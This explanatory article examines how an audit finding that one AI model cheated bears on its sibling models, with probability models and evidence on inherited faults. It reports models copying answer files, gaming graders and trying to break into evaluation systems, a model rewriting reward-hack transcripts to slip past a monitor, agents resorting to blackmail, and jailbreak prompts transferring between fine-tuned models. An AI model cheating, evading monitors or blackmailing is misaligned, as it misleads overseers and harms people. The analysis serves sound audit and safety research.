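# What an audit of one AI model says about its sibling models

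## What are sibling models, and what is an audit of them looking for?

Sibling models are AI models that share at least one major component. They may share base weights (the numerical parameters produced by pretraining, the first and longest phase of training), the training pipeline that turns those weights into a finished model, the scaffold that lets the model use tools, or the serving stack that runs it and logs what it does. Developers often release models in families, but an auditor may examine only one member. If the auditor finds that this model cheated, on a test or in real work, customers, regulators and the developer have to decide what the finding means for the other members, which perhaps nobody has examined.

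### How one set of weights becomes several products

Olmo 3, a family from the Allen Institute for AI, is unusually well documented because the institute published the data, code, and intermediate and finished models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model trained in three stages. The first, pretraining, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (word fragments) of crawled text, academic papers and other material. The second was much shorter and used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The third prepared the model for long documents. The institute then made three kinds of model from these base weights. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly, and the RL-Zero models are for research on reinforcement learning.

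The later training, or post-training, uses up to three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning matters most here because if a model stumbles on a way to score well without doing the task, training reinforces that behaviour.

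Reusing base weights saves a lot of time. For the larger Think model, with 32 billion parameters, training the base took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. A developer that already has the base can make another product from it in roughly nine more days.

Some siblings are more closely related than others. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes the smaller Olmo 3 base model and its 12 descendants. According to *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), the first Instruct version began from the weights of the first Think version rather than from the base model, so those two lines share a round of fine-tuning that the RL-Zero models never had. A fault introduced in that round could therefore appear in the Think and Instruct models but not in the RL-Zero models.

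Models can also be siblings without sharing any weights. A modern training pipeline (the data, environments, reward code and procedures applied to the base weights) contains other models, which write training examples, filter text and grade answers. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) traced 1,060 such dependencies behind four releases, a count it describes as a lower bound because it covers only what developers had declared. In Olmo 3's pipeline, one outside model, Qwen3 32B, both generated material for preference tuning and judged answers during reinforcement learning. If a judge like this consistently misses some kind of flaw, every model it grades can learn to exploit that.

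On their own, a language model's weights only turn text into more text. The scaffold is the software that lets the model act as an agent. It gives the model files, tools, memory and standing instructions, and calls it repeatedly until a job is done. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that running code lets an agent act very flexibly, which also gives it many new ways to get around a test.

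Two siblings can differ only in their serving stack, the hardware and software that run the model for its users, including input filters and logs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model, with additional safeguards on Fable. In the previous version, according to the news article *Behold Mythos!*, classifiers screened each prompt to Fable 5, which could be set to refuse a flagged prompt or pass it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. So an auditor who tests Fable 5 through its public interface may be auditing Opus 4.8 on some prompts.

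Two models from the same developer are not necessarily siblings in any useful sense. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents hard assignments with planted opportunities to cheat, and averaged the results over ten categories of task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 11% and its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46%; OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 47% and its GPT-6 Sol 72%. These gaps show that a brand name is a poor guide to what two models share. They do not show how far models with the same base weights can differ, because the benchmark compares products rather than lineages.

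### Four models, one failed audit

Suppose a developer has released four models, A, B, C and D, all trained from the same base weights. A single logging system records what they do. An auditor has examined A and found that it copied from a file of reference answers on several coding tests. Nobody has audited B, C or D. This example and any numbers in it are invented.

A's behaviour may have a shared cause, a fault in a component that several siblings have in common. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) discloses one such fault, a technical error that exposed the reasoning text of three Claude models to their reward code. Alternatively, the cause may be specific to A, such as a badly built training task that the developer used only for A. The copied answers look the same in both cases, so someone has to look at how the developer built A to tell which it is.

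Spillover is the effect of A's result on beliefs about, restrictions on or penalties for the other three. Good results can cause it as well as bad ones. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5, found a low level of misaligned behaviour such as deception, and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model is the same. That inference is sensible for behaviour that comes from the weights, but weaker for behaviour that depends on filters. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) switched off the developers' cyber classifiers in one set of tests to measure what the underlying models could do, and cautioned that the public does not get the models in that condition.

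### What the auditor is looking for

From here on, an audit means a check of a model or its developer against a stated rule, whether by the developer or an outsider. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party scrutiny of the leading companies, defines the word more strictly, as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party. Its list of useful evidence includes the lineage of model families and the logs of deployed systems, the two things A to D have in common. A finding is an audit result that reports a breach, and a clean result is one that reports none.

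The breach at issue is cheating, which means getting a good result by a forbidden route. Evaluators define it slightly differently. Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a test is meant to measure and how the test works in practice. They sort the cases into solution contamination, where the model gets hold of the answer, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as any shortcut to the goal that falls outside the task's scope or violates its explicit prohibitions. Phan and colleagues base their definition on what the person setting the task could reasonably expect, even if nobody spelled it out.

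The choice matters in borderline cases. Phan and colleagues avoid obviously impossible tasks, since an agent might reasonably conclude that the task is broken and try to repair it. AISI, by contrast, reports a stark case of cheating in which a model faced an accidentally unsolvable task and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. AISI says that its label does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive.

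AISI also found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it some of the time. If the rule were that a model must *never* try to cheat, all of them would fail, and we would learn little about A in particular. An audit therefore needs to define the behavior it is looking for and set a threshold for how often a model can attempt it.

Auditors make two kinds of error. A false positive is a finding where there was no breach. For example, if A had listed a folder's contents, seen a file with a name like "answers", and gone back to work, a monitor might wrongly flag that. Phan and colleagues do not count it as a breach, because their tests allow a model to come across the clue as long as it doesn't follow it. The other error is missing a real breach. An audit's sensitivity is the probability that it reports a breach when there is one.

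Sensitivity depends heavily on how often the model cheats and how many runs the auditor reads. If a model cheats in a fraction r of its runs, independently from one run to the next, the chance that n runs include at least one case is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. Hamin and Edelman found successful cheating in at least 4.8% of the logs from an internal test of exploiting software vulnerabilities, and in at least 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Suppose A cheats at those rates, and an auditor reads 100 logs and recognises every cheat. The auditor has a 99% chance of finding at least one cheat at the higher rate, but only a 26% chance at the lower, so roughly three in four audits at the lower rate would miss the cheating.

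Real auditors miss some cheats. Anthropic tested the monitor it uses during reinforcement learning on a varied set of known reward hacks (tricks for earning the reward without doing the task), and the monitor caught about 90% of them often enough to rate them a severe issue. Anthropic then had Claude Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably caught. Mythos Preview could see the monitor's reasoning and had as many as ten rounds to revise, and about 40% of those hacks fell below the threshold. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically harsh because it does not train its models against the monitor. Even so, a single sensitivity figure applies only to breaches like those in the test.

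Seeded violations are breaches that someone plants to see whether the system catches them. They are a full test only if they also pass through the logging system. Giving transcripts directly to a monitor tests whether it can recognise cheating, but not whether the logs would have recorded the cheating.

### Cheating by the model and cheating by the developer

Developers can cheat as well as models, for instance by training a model on the test questions. Stein, Brown and colleagues found both kinds of cheating in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*. On Cybench they identified 16 successful runs, 3.4% of the total, in which the model had cheated. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public ranking of agents that work through a computer's command line, they concluded that the top entry's scaffold was covertly supplying answers to the model inside it. On two tasks the scaffold's instruction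 files clearly contained the exact answer needed to pass. When they replaced the runs that referred to such files with results from the next-best entry built on the same model, the pass rate fell from 81.8% to 71.7% and the entry fell from first place to 14th. To their knowledge the files are unpublished, so they relied on the text visible in the submitted logs. The evidence of cheating is therefore firmer for those two tasks than for the full ten-point drop.

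In that case the fault was in the scaffold. The company that trained the model had no evident part in it, and a penalty on every product built on the same weights would have punished the wrong people.

Getting the attribution right is important because a model has no money or contracts to lose, so fines and bans fall on its developer. If A copies answers, the company that made it may have done anything from making an honest oversight in training to releasing a model it knew to cheat, and A's logs are not enough to establish which. Developers do have some influence over whether their models cheat, though. AISI saw no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and it infers that training techniques, which developers choose, do much to shape the behaviour.

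### Three different things called correlation

People often say that the risks or audits of models in a family are "correlated". The word covers three separate situations that share the same arithmetic. Suppose an event has a one in ten chance of happening to each of the four models. If the four chances are independent, the event happens to all four once in 10,000 times, and to at least one of them 34% of the time. If a single cause determines the outcome for all four, the event happens to all of them one time in ten and otherwise to none. Correlation changes how often the models are affected together, but each model's chance stays at one in ten and the average number affected stays at 0.4.

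In the first situation, the event is a model having the fault. When faults occur together, a finding on A is evidence about B, because the cause of A's fault may be in a component that B also uses.

The correlated event can also be selection for an audit. Audits are correlated when the selection rule is to audit all the contestants or none of them. The contestants may be rivals rather than siblings, such as entrants on one leaderboard. An all-or-none rule can change how tempting it is to cheat, but it gives no evidence that B has a fault.

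An audit can also miss a model's cheating and come back clean. A common detection failure occurs when the same fault in logging or testing causes the audits of several models to miss cheating, so clean results for B, C and D can all be worthless.

Confusing them leads to bad remedies. If the logging system that serves A to D drops the records that would show cheating, auditing all four on the same day or auditing them twice does not help. Some record-keeping is already shared across models. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic will keep business customers' data for 30 days under one policy for Mythos 5, Fable 5 and future models at least as capable. A mistake in carrying out that policy could affect the evidence on every model it covers, though the policy itself is not a fault.

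### What to believe, what to restrict, whom to penalise

After the finding on A, three decisions are waiting about B, and the same evidence can justify one of them without justifying the next.

The finding may raise the probability that B has the same fault from 5% to 20%, or barely change it. This estimate can change without proof that B has the fault.

A restriction, such as limiting B's access to the internet or requiring a new audit before wider release, is a precaution and doesn't imply that B is faulty. It makes sense when the expected harm it prevents outweighs its drawbacks. Suppose a faulty B in full use would do 100 units of harm, and restricting B until it is audited would prevent that harm but have drawbacks equivalent to 5 units. If there is a 20% chance that B is faulty, the expected harm is 20 units, so the restriction is worthwhile, as it would be at any probability above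 5%.

A penalty is imposed for a breach, as a deterrent. A 20% chance that B has the fault is far too low to justify one. Four out of five penalties imposed on that basis would punish a developer for a fault that B did not have, and a developer that expects to be penalized whether or not B is sound has less reason to make it sound.

A restriction differs from a penalty in its grounds, not in how much it hurts the developer. A month's restriction on a popular model could easily hurt more than a fine. But a restriction should end once an adequate audit clears B, whereas a penalty for a proven breach can stand after the developer has fixed the fault. *Frontier AI Auditing* has a proposal of each kind. Certificates would lose their standing automatically when a system changes materially, with no suggestion of wrongdoing. Companies that discover a violation through systematic auditing, disclose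 it promptly and correct it could receive a reduced penalty. Under rules like these, a developer that itself reported A's cheating might pay a smaller fine for A and still have to hold B back until someone had examined it.

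## How much should a finding on one model change what we believe about its siblings?

The auditor has reported a breach by A, and nobody has examined B. How much the finding should raise the probability that B cheats depends on four things: how likely a shared fault was before the audit, how often such a fault leads a model to cheat, how often models cheat without it, and how reliable the audit is. A simple probability model combines them.

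### One possible cause, several possible effects

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach illustrated this structure in 1956 with the example of a travelling theatre company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) adds numbers to his example. The leading man and the leading lady usually eat at the same restaurants, where the food is tainted one time in ten. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill when the food is tainted and a 10% chance otherwise, so each is ill 17% of the time overall. But if the leading man is ill, the chance that the leading lady is also ill rises to about 43%. Neither infects the other, but his illness is evidence that the food was tainted, which would affect them both.

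Once we know whether the food was tainted, his illness is no further evidence about hers. In Reichenbach's terms, the cause "screens off" one effect from the other. In the model below, we likewise assume that only the shared fault connects A and B.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| c | probability that a shared fault exists | 0.10 |
| a | probability that a model cheats if the shared fault exists | 0.80 |
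| b | probability that a model cheats if it does not | 0.05 |
| s | sensitivity of the audit | 0.60 |
| f | false-positive rate: probability of a finding on a model that does not cheat | 0.02 |

A model counts as cheating here if it cheats often enough to cross the audit's threshold. Before any audit, the probability that B cheats is ca + (1 − c)b, or 12.5%.

Among 10,000 families of models like this one, each with an audit of model A, 1,000 would have the shared fault, and the audit would report a breach in 484 of those. It would also report a breach in 441 of the other 9,000 families, where some reports would be false alarms and others would be real cheating with a cause specific to A. That makes 925 findings, of which 52% come from families with the shared fault. B cheats in 80% of the 484 families and in 5% of the 441, or about 409 of the 925. So after a finding on A, the probability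 that B cheats is about 44%.

In symbols, let p₁ be the chance of a finding on A if the shared fault exists, and p₀ the chance if it does not:

p₁ = as + (1 − a)f = 0.484

p₀ = bs + (1 − b)f = 0.049

The probability of a shared fault after a finding, q, is then

q = cp₁ / (cp₁ + (1 − c)p₀) = 0.523

and the probability that B cheats is b + (a − b)q. For a clean result, replace p₁ with 1 − p₁ and p₀ with 1 − p₀. This gives q = 0.057, and B's probability falls to about 9%.

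The 44% already allows for the chance that the finding about A is a false alarm. Of the 925 findings, 175 are false alarms, so A cheated in 81% of cases. If someone reads A's transcripts and confirms the cheating, the probability that B cheats rises to 53%; if the finding turns out to be a false alarm, it drops to just under 7%.

### Why a clean result moves belief so little

A finding on A raises B's probability by about 32 percentage points, while a clean result lowers it by only three. This difference comes from how rare findings are, not from a bias against the developer. Before the audit, the possible changes in belief, weighted by their probabilities, must average to zero. Otherwise, we could predict which way the audit would move our belief and should have moved it already. Only 9.25% of the audits in the example produce a finding, so each finding has to move belief nearly ten times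 as far as each clean result.

The asymmetry therefore reverses when more than half of audits would report a breach. With the other values in the table, no value of c would reverse it. Even if the shared fault were certain, the audit would report a breach only 48% of the time, because it misses too many breaches. The reversal requires both widespread cheating and a good audit. If c were 0.80 and s were 0.90, the estimate for B would start at 65%, rise to 78% after a finding on A and fall to 46% after a clean result.

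A more sensitive audit helps the developer of an honest model, but only up to a point. Even if an audit of A never missed cheating, a clean result would still leave a 6.7% chance that B cheats. Faults that B doesn't share with A account for 5%, and no amount of work on A can reduce that.

A finding on A is also weaker evidence about B when models often cheat for reasons they don't share. If b, the rate of this private cheating, were 0.20, our estimate for B would start at 26%, and a finding on A would raise it only to 37%. This is another reason not to count every attempt as a breach. Given AISI's results, b would then be close to one, and a finding on A would be almost no evidence about B.

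### What finding the cause changes

So far we have used only the audit's result as evidence. The auditor or the developer can also find out *why* A cheated, and the reason can change what we believe about B more than the result did.

Suppose investigators trace A's behaviour to a bug in reward code that all four models used. The shared fault is then certain, and the probability that B shows the same behaviour is a, or 80%. If they instead establish that there is no shared fault, the probability is b, or 5%, which is lower than it was before anyone audited A. In both cases the original finding no longer affects the estimate for B, because it mattered only as evidence of a shared fault, and the investigators now know directly whether there is one.

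Ruling out a shared fault is difficult, though. Suppose a search of the common components would find the fault 90% of the time if it were there, and it finds nothing. The probability of a shared fault falls from 52% to 10%, and the probability that B has the fault falls to about 12%. That is roughly what it was before the finding, even though the search was fairly thorough.

The search also has to cover every component that the models share. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry notes that when two effects have two separate common causes, we should not expect knowing the state of one cause to remove the correlation. If A and B share both base weights and a scaffold, the scaffold is still a reason to worry about B even after the weights are found to be sound.

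Investigators may also find a private cause and stop before examining the shared components. Suppose they discover that the developer trained only A on a badly built task, which would have made A cheat with or without a shared fault. A's cheating is then no longer evidence of a shared fault, so the probability of one returns to 10%, and B's probability of cheating returns to 12.5%. B's probability should not drop to 5%, because a shared fault was possible before the audit and nobody has tested for it since.

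*Explaining 'explaining away'* (Wellman and Henrion, 1993) describes this common pattern of reasoning, in which confirming one cause of an event reduces the need to invoke others. The reduction is larger when the private cause is more likely to produce the event by itself. If the bad training task alone would have led A to cheat only half the time, and the task and the shared fault together 90% of the time, the finding on A is still some evidence about B, and the estimate for B is about 17%.

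Explaining away also works with indirect evidence, such as an audit result. Druzdzel and Henrion (2013) proved this in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* for causes that can each produce the effect independently of the others. Given any evidence for the effect, learning that one cause is present lowers the probability of the rest.

But when two causes work together, finding one can make the other more likely. Suppose someone accidentally left an answer file in A's test folder, and a model copies from such a file only if its training has taught it to look for shortcuts. Although the file is private to A, finding it is no reason to worry less about B, because A also needed the tendency to look for shortcuts, which may come from shared training. Druzdzel and Henrion also constructed a subtler case with three causes. Evidence for one of the first two makes the other less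 likely, as usual, if the state of the third is known, but can make it more likely if the third is unknown. So an investigator needs to show that a private cause was enough by itself before using it to clear the siblings.

They should also check where a cause that seems private to A came from. If the script that generated A's bad training task also generated tasks for B, the cause isn't private to A.

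### Why five clean siblings are not five separate reassurances

Suppose the auditor examines C next, before B. A second finding would raise B's probability from 44% to 74%. A clean result on C would lower it to 33%, still far above where it began, so a clean result on one sibling does not fully offset a finding on another.

If every audit comes back clean, each one reassures us less than the one before. In a larger family with the same invented values, the probability that B is faulty starts at 12.5% and falls to 9.3%, 7.4%, 6.3%, 5.7% and 5.4% after one to five clean siblings. The first clean audit lowers it by 3.2 percentage points and the fifth by only 0.3. By then the shared fault is almost ruled out, and most of the remaining probability comes from the chance that B has a fault of its own.

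These calculations use only the number of findings and clean results, not which sibling produced them. This assumes the models are what statisticians call *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping their labels would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Real siblings often aren't exchangeable. In the Olmo 3 family, the Instruct model is more closely related to the Think model than to the RL-Zero model, so a clean result on Think is better evidence about Instruct than a clean result on RL-Zero, but an auditor who only counted clean siblings would give both results equal weight.

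A customer may also want to know something broader, such as what share of this developer's models cheat. Five siblings are a poor sample for that purpose, for the same reason that five members of one household are a poor sample of a town. Survey statisticians have a standard correction. Let r now stand for the average correlation between the results for two siblings. If n results were independent, the variance of their total would be n times the variance of one. With correlation, as a short derivation in Kish et al. (1975), in *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys*, shows, it is n + n(n − 1)r times as large. The ratio of the two, 1 + (n − 1)r, is the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size:

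n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, define the effective sample size as the size of the simple random sample that would give the same precision. For five siblings and r = 0.5, it is 5/3, or about 1.7. For a hundred siblings it is just under two, and it can never exceed two, because the formula approaches 1/r as n grows. The choice of 0.5 is close to the correlation of 0.46 between A cheating and B cheating that the table's invented values imply. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached a similar result for sources whose errors are correlated, where the upper bounds on what the sources can tell us together tend to be remarkably low.

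Language models can give strongly correlated answers even when they come from different developers. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, Hirsch, Raab and colleagues (2026) asked five models whether each of some 65,000 software packages was related to cryptography. The variance in the number of "yes" votes per package was about three times what it would have been if the models had voted independently. From this they estimated a correlation of about 0.52 and an effective sample size of 1.6, meaning that the five models provided about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. This estimate is hard to apply to audits because it counts all agreement, including agreement on correct answers, which doesn't indicate a shared fault, such as when all five models recognise an obvious encryption library.

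*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) addressed the question of siblings more directly by comparing 17 visual question-answering models from eight families. The correlation between models in which questions they answered correctly was 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. By a different measure of effective number, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters on the main benchmark. Family membership clearly mattered, but most of the correlation was also present across families, presumably because some questions are hard for every model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that small models' errors were correlated when they estimated quantities, but found no distinguishable family effect. Knowing whether two models share a family therefore does not settle the value of r, which can be above zero even across families.

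None of these experiments measured cheating. They are evidence that the correction can be large, but they don't establish the value of r for any particular fault. The formula also assumes that the audits don't all miss a fault for the same reason.

### Why the auditor looked at A

So far we have assumed that A could be any of the four models. In practice, someone chooses which model to audit, and the reason for the choice can change what the result means for B.

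Auditors often pick a model because it looks suspicious. If the suspicion was about something specific to A, the finding is weaker evidence about B. Suppose the auditor knew that only A had trained on a dubious set of tasks, which gave it a 40% chance of cheating without the shared fault and an 87% chance with it. Finding that A cheats would then raise the probability that B cheats from 12.5% to only 19%, because A was quite likely to cheat even without the shared fault.

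If the suspicion was about something A and B share, it applies directly to B. For example, an employee might have reported a bug in the reward code before the audit. If c was 0.30 given that report, B's risk would start at 27.5%, and a finding on A would raise it to 66%. An auditor would underestimate the risk by leaving the report out, and overestimate it by counting the report again after the audit as new evidence.

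A tip that model A's outputs look odd makes it less likely that a finding of cheating by A is a false alarm, so it strengthens an unconfirmed finding. Once someone has confirmed that A cheated, this adds no further evidence about A's sibling B, provided that the tip was evidence only of A's behaviour.

Auditing only suspicious models also biases the records that people might use to estimate c. Suppose that 10% of a large group of models have a shared fault, that 5% have a private fault, and that the two occur independently. If auditors open a file on every model with either fault, about 69% of the files will involve a shared fault, nearly seven times the true rate. A shared fault will appear in every file without a private fault, but in only a tenth of the files with one. Someone who read only the files would conclude that private faults protect models from shared ones, when the pattern comes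 entirely from leaving out the models with neither fault.

Developers have a different motive when they choose which model to submit. In the extreme case, the developer knows exactly which of its four models cheat and submits an honest one whenever it has one. With the original values of c, a, b, s and f, the submitted model now comes back clean 96% of the time, and after a clean result the probability that B cheats is about 13%, slightly higher than the 12.5% we started from. The probability rises because submitting an honest model leaves any cheats among the models the developer held back.

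| How A was chosen | B after a finding on A | B after a clean result on A |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 44% | 9% |
| By a developer that knows which models cheat | 61% | 13% |

A bad finding on a model that the developer picked is stronger evidence against its siblings than the same finding on a random one, because if even the best candidate fails, the developer may have had no honest model to send. If the developer had only a hunch about its models, the figures would fall between the two rows. Choosing the model at random, after the developer has declared the whole family, removes the distortion caused by the developer's choice.

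### When nobody knows c or a

The main objection to this arithmetic is that c and a are hardly ever known. No register records how many AI model families had a shared fault, and the files that exist suffer from the selection just described. Published evidence on a is indirect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, finds that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often if they share a developer, but giving a wrong answer is different from cheating. Borrowing a value from another setting is also risky. Kalton and colleagues warn survey designers against adopting a design effect from a previous survey without examining its components. The same caution applies here because a tendency to copy answer files and a leak in a particular scaffold may spread among siblings at very different rates. A figure such as 44% can therefore look far more exact than the evidence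 justifies.

The objection is right about the 44%. But to make a decision about B, we only need to know which side of a threshold its probability falls on, and a range of values for c and a may be enough for that. Suppose people who know the developer's systems agree that c is between 0.05 and 0.20 and a is between 0.40 and 0.90. The table shows B's probability for the four combinations of these lowest and highest values, with b, s and f as before.

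| c | a | Before the audit | After a finding on A | After a clean result on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 7% | 12% | 6% |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 9% | 36% | 7% |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 12% | 25% | 11% |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 22% | 67% | 14% |

After a finding, the probability that B is faulty could be anywhere from 12% to 67%. If restricting a faulty B would still prevent 100 units of harm, but the drawbacks are now only 10 units, the threshold for restricting it is 10%. All four corners are above that threshold, so people who disagree about both c and a can still agree to restrict B.

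If the drawbacks were worth 30 units, whether restriction is worthwhile would differ between the corners, entirely because of a. Restriction is worthwhile when a is 0.90 but not when it is 0.40, at either end of c's range. The investigators should therefore first study how reliably such a fault produces cheating, and leave how common shared faults are for later.

A more cautious approach is available when people cannot agree even on a range for the correlations. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) studies a decision-maker who understands each source of information separately but does not know how the sources are correlated, and who wants the best guaranteed payoff under the worst possible correlation. With two possible states of the world and two possible actions, one such strategy is to use only a single source. The result appears to fit our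 case, since B either cheats or does not, and the developer either restricts it or does not. The developer would then act on whichever of the clean results on A, C and D was most informative about B, rather than adding them up. But the result assumes that each source is well understood in isolation, and we already need some idea of c and a to interpret even A's audit alone as evidence about B. The approach guards against overcounting the evidence from siblings, but it cannot supply those missing values.

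The other parameters should be checked in the same way, and some are easier to estimate. If the false-positive rate in the original example rises from 2% to 10%, B's probability after a finding on A drops from 44% to 28%. An auditor can measure that rate by running the audit on models known to be honest, and can remove most of the doubt about a particular finding by reading A's transcripts. Neither step requires estimating how common shared faults are.

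## Which faults spread through shared weights, training, scaffolds and serving software?

Siblings can inherit a fault through any component they share, but the component affects which of them are at risk and how likely each is to show it. A fault in base weights can reach every model trained from them, while a bug on a group of servers can affect models from different generations and disappear when an engineer reverts a change. Much of this difference enters the probability model through a, the chance that a model misbehaves if the shared fault exists. Most of the experiments and incidents below involve weak safeguards, memorised test questions, odd preferences or garbled text rather than cheating, so they are better evidence of how faults spread than of how often siblings cheat.

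### Weaknesses that survive fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model keeps much of what its parent model learned, which can include the parent's weaknesses. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One Leak Away* with adversarial prompts, which are inputs optimised to make a model give answers it should refuse. They built the prompts on several publicly released models and tried them on five fine-tuned variants of each. In every setting, prompts built on a variant's own parent worked significantly better than prompts built on an unrelated model. A simple classifier given only the parent's internal activations could also predict which prompts would work on the variants, which suggests that the weakness existed before fine-tuning.

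The parent models in this study had already had safety training, though, so the variants inherited from both the base weights and an early round of post-training. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. Tan and colleagues also designed a defence that reduced the transfer while keeping the fine-tuned models useful.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) argues that weaknesses pass only from parent to child, because fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and changes nothing in the parent. If A acquired its fault in its own fine-tuning, the fault cannot pass back to the parent and on to B. So it helps to run the failed test on the closest common ancestor of A and B. If the ancestor fails too, B is at risk. If it passes, A probably acquired the fault later, though B may have gone through the same later training. A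 base model may also pass only because it cannot yet do the task.

An outside auditor may not know which models share an ancestor, since model-sharing sites rely on what developers declare. Ogawa and colleagues built 25 model family trees with known parentage and tried to reconstruct them from the probabilities the models assign to given text. When they used the original fine-tuning examples as that text, their method identified the right parent 74% of the time, compared with roughly 13% to 17% for a random guess. An auditor could use the method to check a declared family, but it assumes the auditor has every model in the tree and a complete list of the tasks the developer might have trained them on.

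In some tests, Claude models acting as agents resorted to blackmail. Anthropic believes the cause is behaviour that the models learned in pretraining and that later training did not suppress enough. Its remedy took several months to develop and used new training data quite unlike the test that had revealed the problem. If a developer applies such a remedy to one model but not to its sibling, both will share the original fault in their base weights, but perhaps only one will show it.

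### Test questions in the training data

Base weights can also contain memorised test answers. Many researchers have used Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, for experiments in mathematical reasoning. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 models the first 60% of each problem in several mathematics benchmarks and asked them to continue the text. The table shows how often a model reproduced the rest of the problem word for word. The last column is for a similarly sized model from Meta.

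| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first row is hard to explain except by memorisation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, against 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which came out after the Qwen models, it scored only 2%. The two AIME rows are a useful comparison because they cover successive years of the same competition, although each has only 30 problems.

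Both Qwen models show the contamination, but to very different degrees on MATH-500. An auditor who found it in one would have had good reason to suspect the other, but could not have reliably estimated how severe it was there. The finding also would not have shown that anyone cheated. Wu and colleagues think the test questions probably entered the training data inadvertently, through web pages and code repositories that contain the benchmarks with their solutions.

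The contamination distorted research that used these models. Several groups had reported that reinforcement learning improved Qwen's mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong. Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the same training did little for Llama or made it worse. The training might have prompted Qwen to recall memorised answers, or Qwen might have been so strong at mathematics that almost any training would help. To test these explanations, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, only correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards, which penalised right answers, quickly made the model worse.

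That favours memorisation as the explanation, but the new problems were pure arithmetic and MATH-500 is more varied, so the comparison changed the type of task as well as its novelty. The Qwen base models also score much worse when a tester wraps each question in the official chat format, and some of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to that format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had already had such training, gained only marginally. Contamination inherited from a shared ancestor can therefore distort one sibling's results much more than another's.

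A company that builds a product on contaminated base weights may report an inflated score without having done anything wrong, and it may have trouble discovering the problem. One common-sense check is to reword the test questions and see whether the model's score drops. To measure how much contamination this check detects, *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) trained four models from different families on the exact wording of 100 test questions. Accuracy on those questions rose by 25 percentage points relative to questions that were not leaked, but it also rose by 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen. Comparing the two versions would reveal only six points, about a quarter of the effect. The 95% interval for the share that the check misses runs from 50% to 113%, so it may detect nothing at all. Passing a rewording test is therefore weak evidence that a model, or anything else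 built from the same weights, is clean.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a more surprising form of transfer, called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers in the right format, and fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining examples. When they asked the student about its favourite animal, it sometimes favoured cats, although its training data never mentioned an animal.

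Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a Qwen2.5 model. They did not find it between models that started from different random weights. This suggested that the effect might require a shared origin, as their theoretical explanation did. If so, an auditor could treat common base weights as the condition for this kind of spread.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also gives shared weights a role in its explanation. Steering pushes a model towards a trait by adding a fixed direction to its internal activations. A direction taken from one model helped most in predicting number sequences that the same model had written. Directions helped less between Qwen2.5 and Olmo 3 Instruct, but they helped in every setting tested between Olmo 3 Instruct and its sibling Olmo 3 Think. This experiment measured how well the models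 predicted text, so it is only indirect evidence that one Olmo model would adopt the other's preferences.

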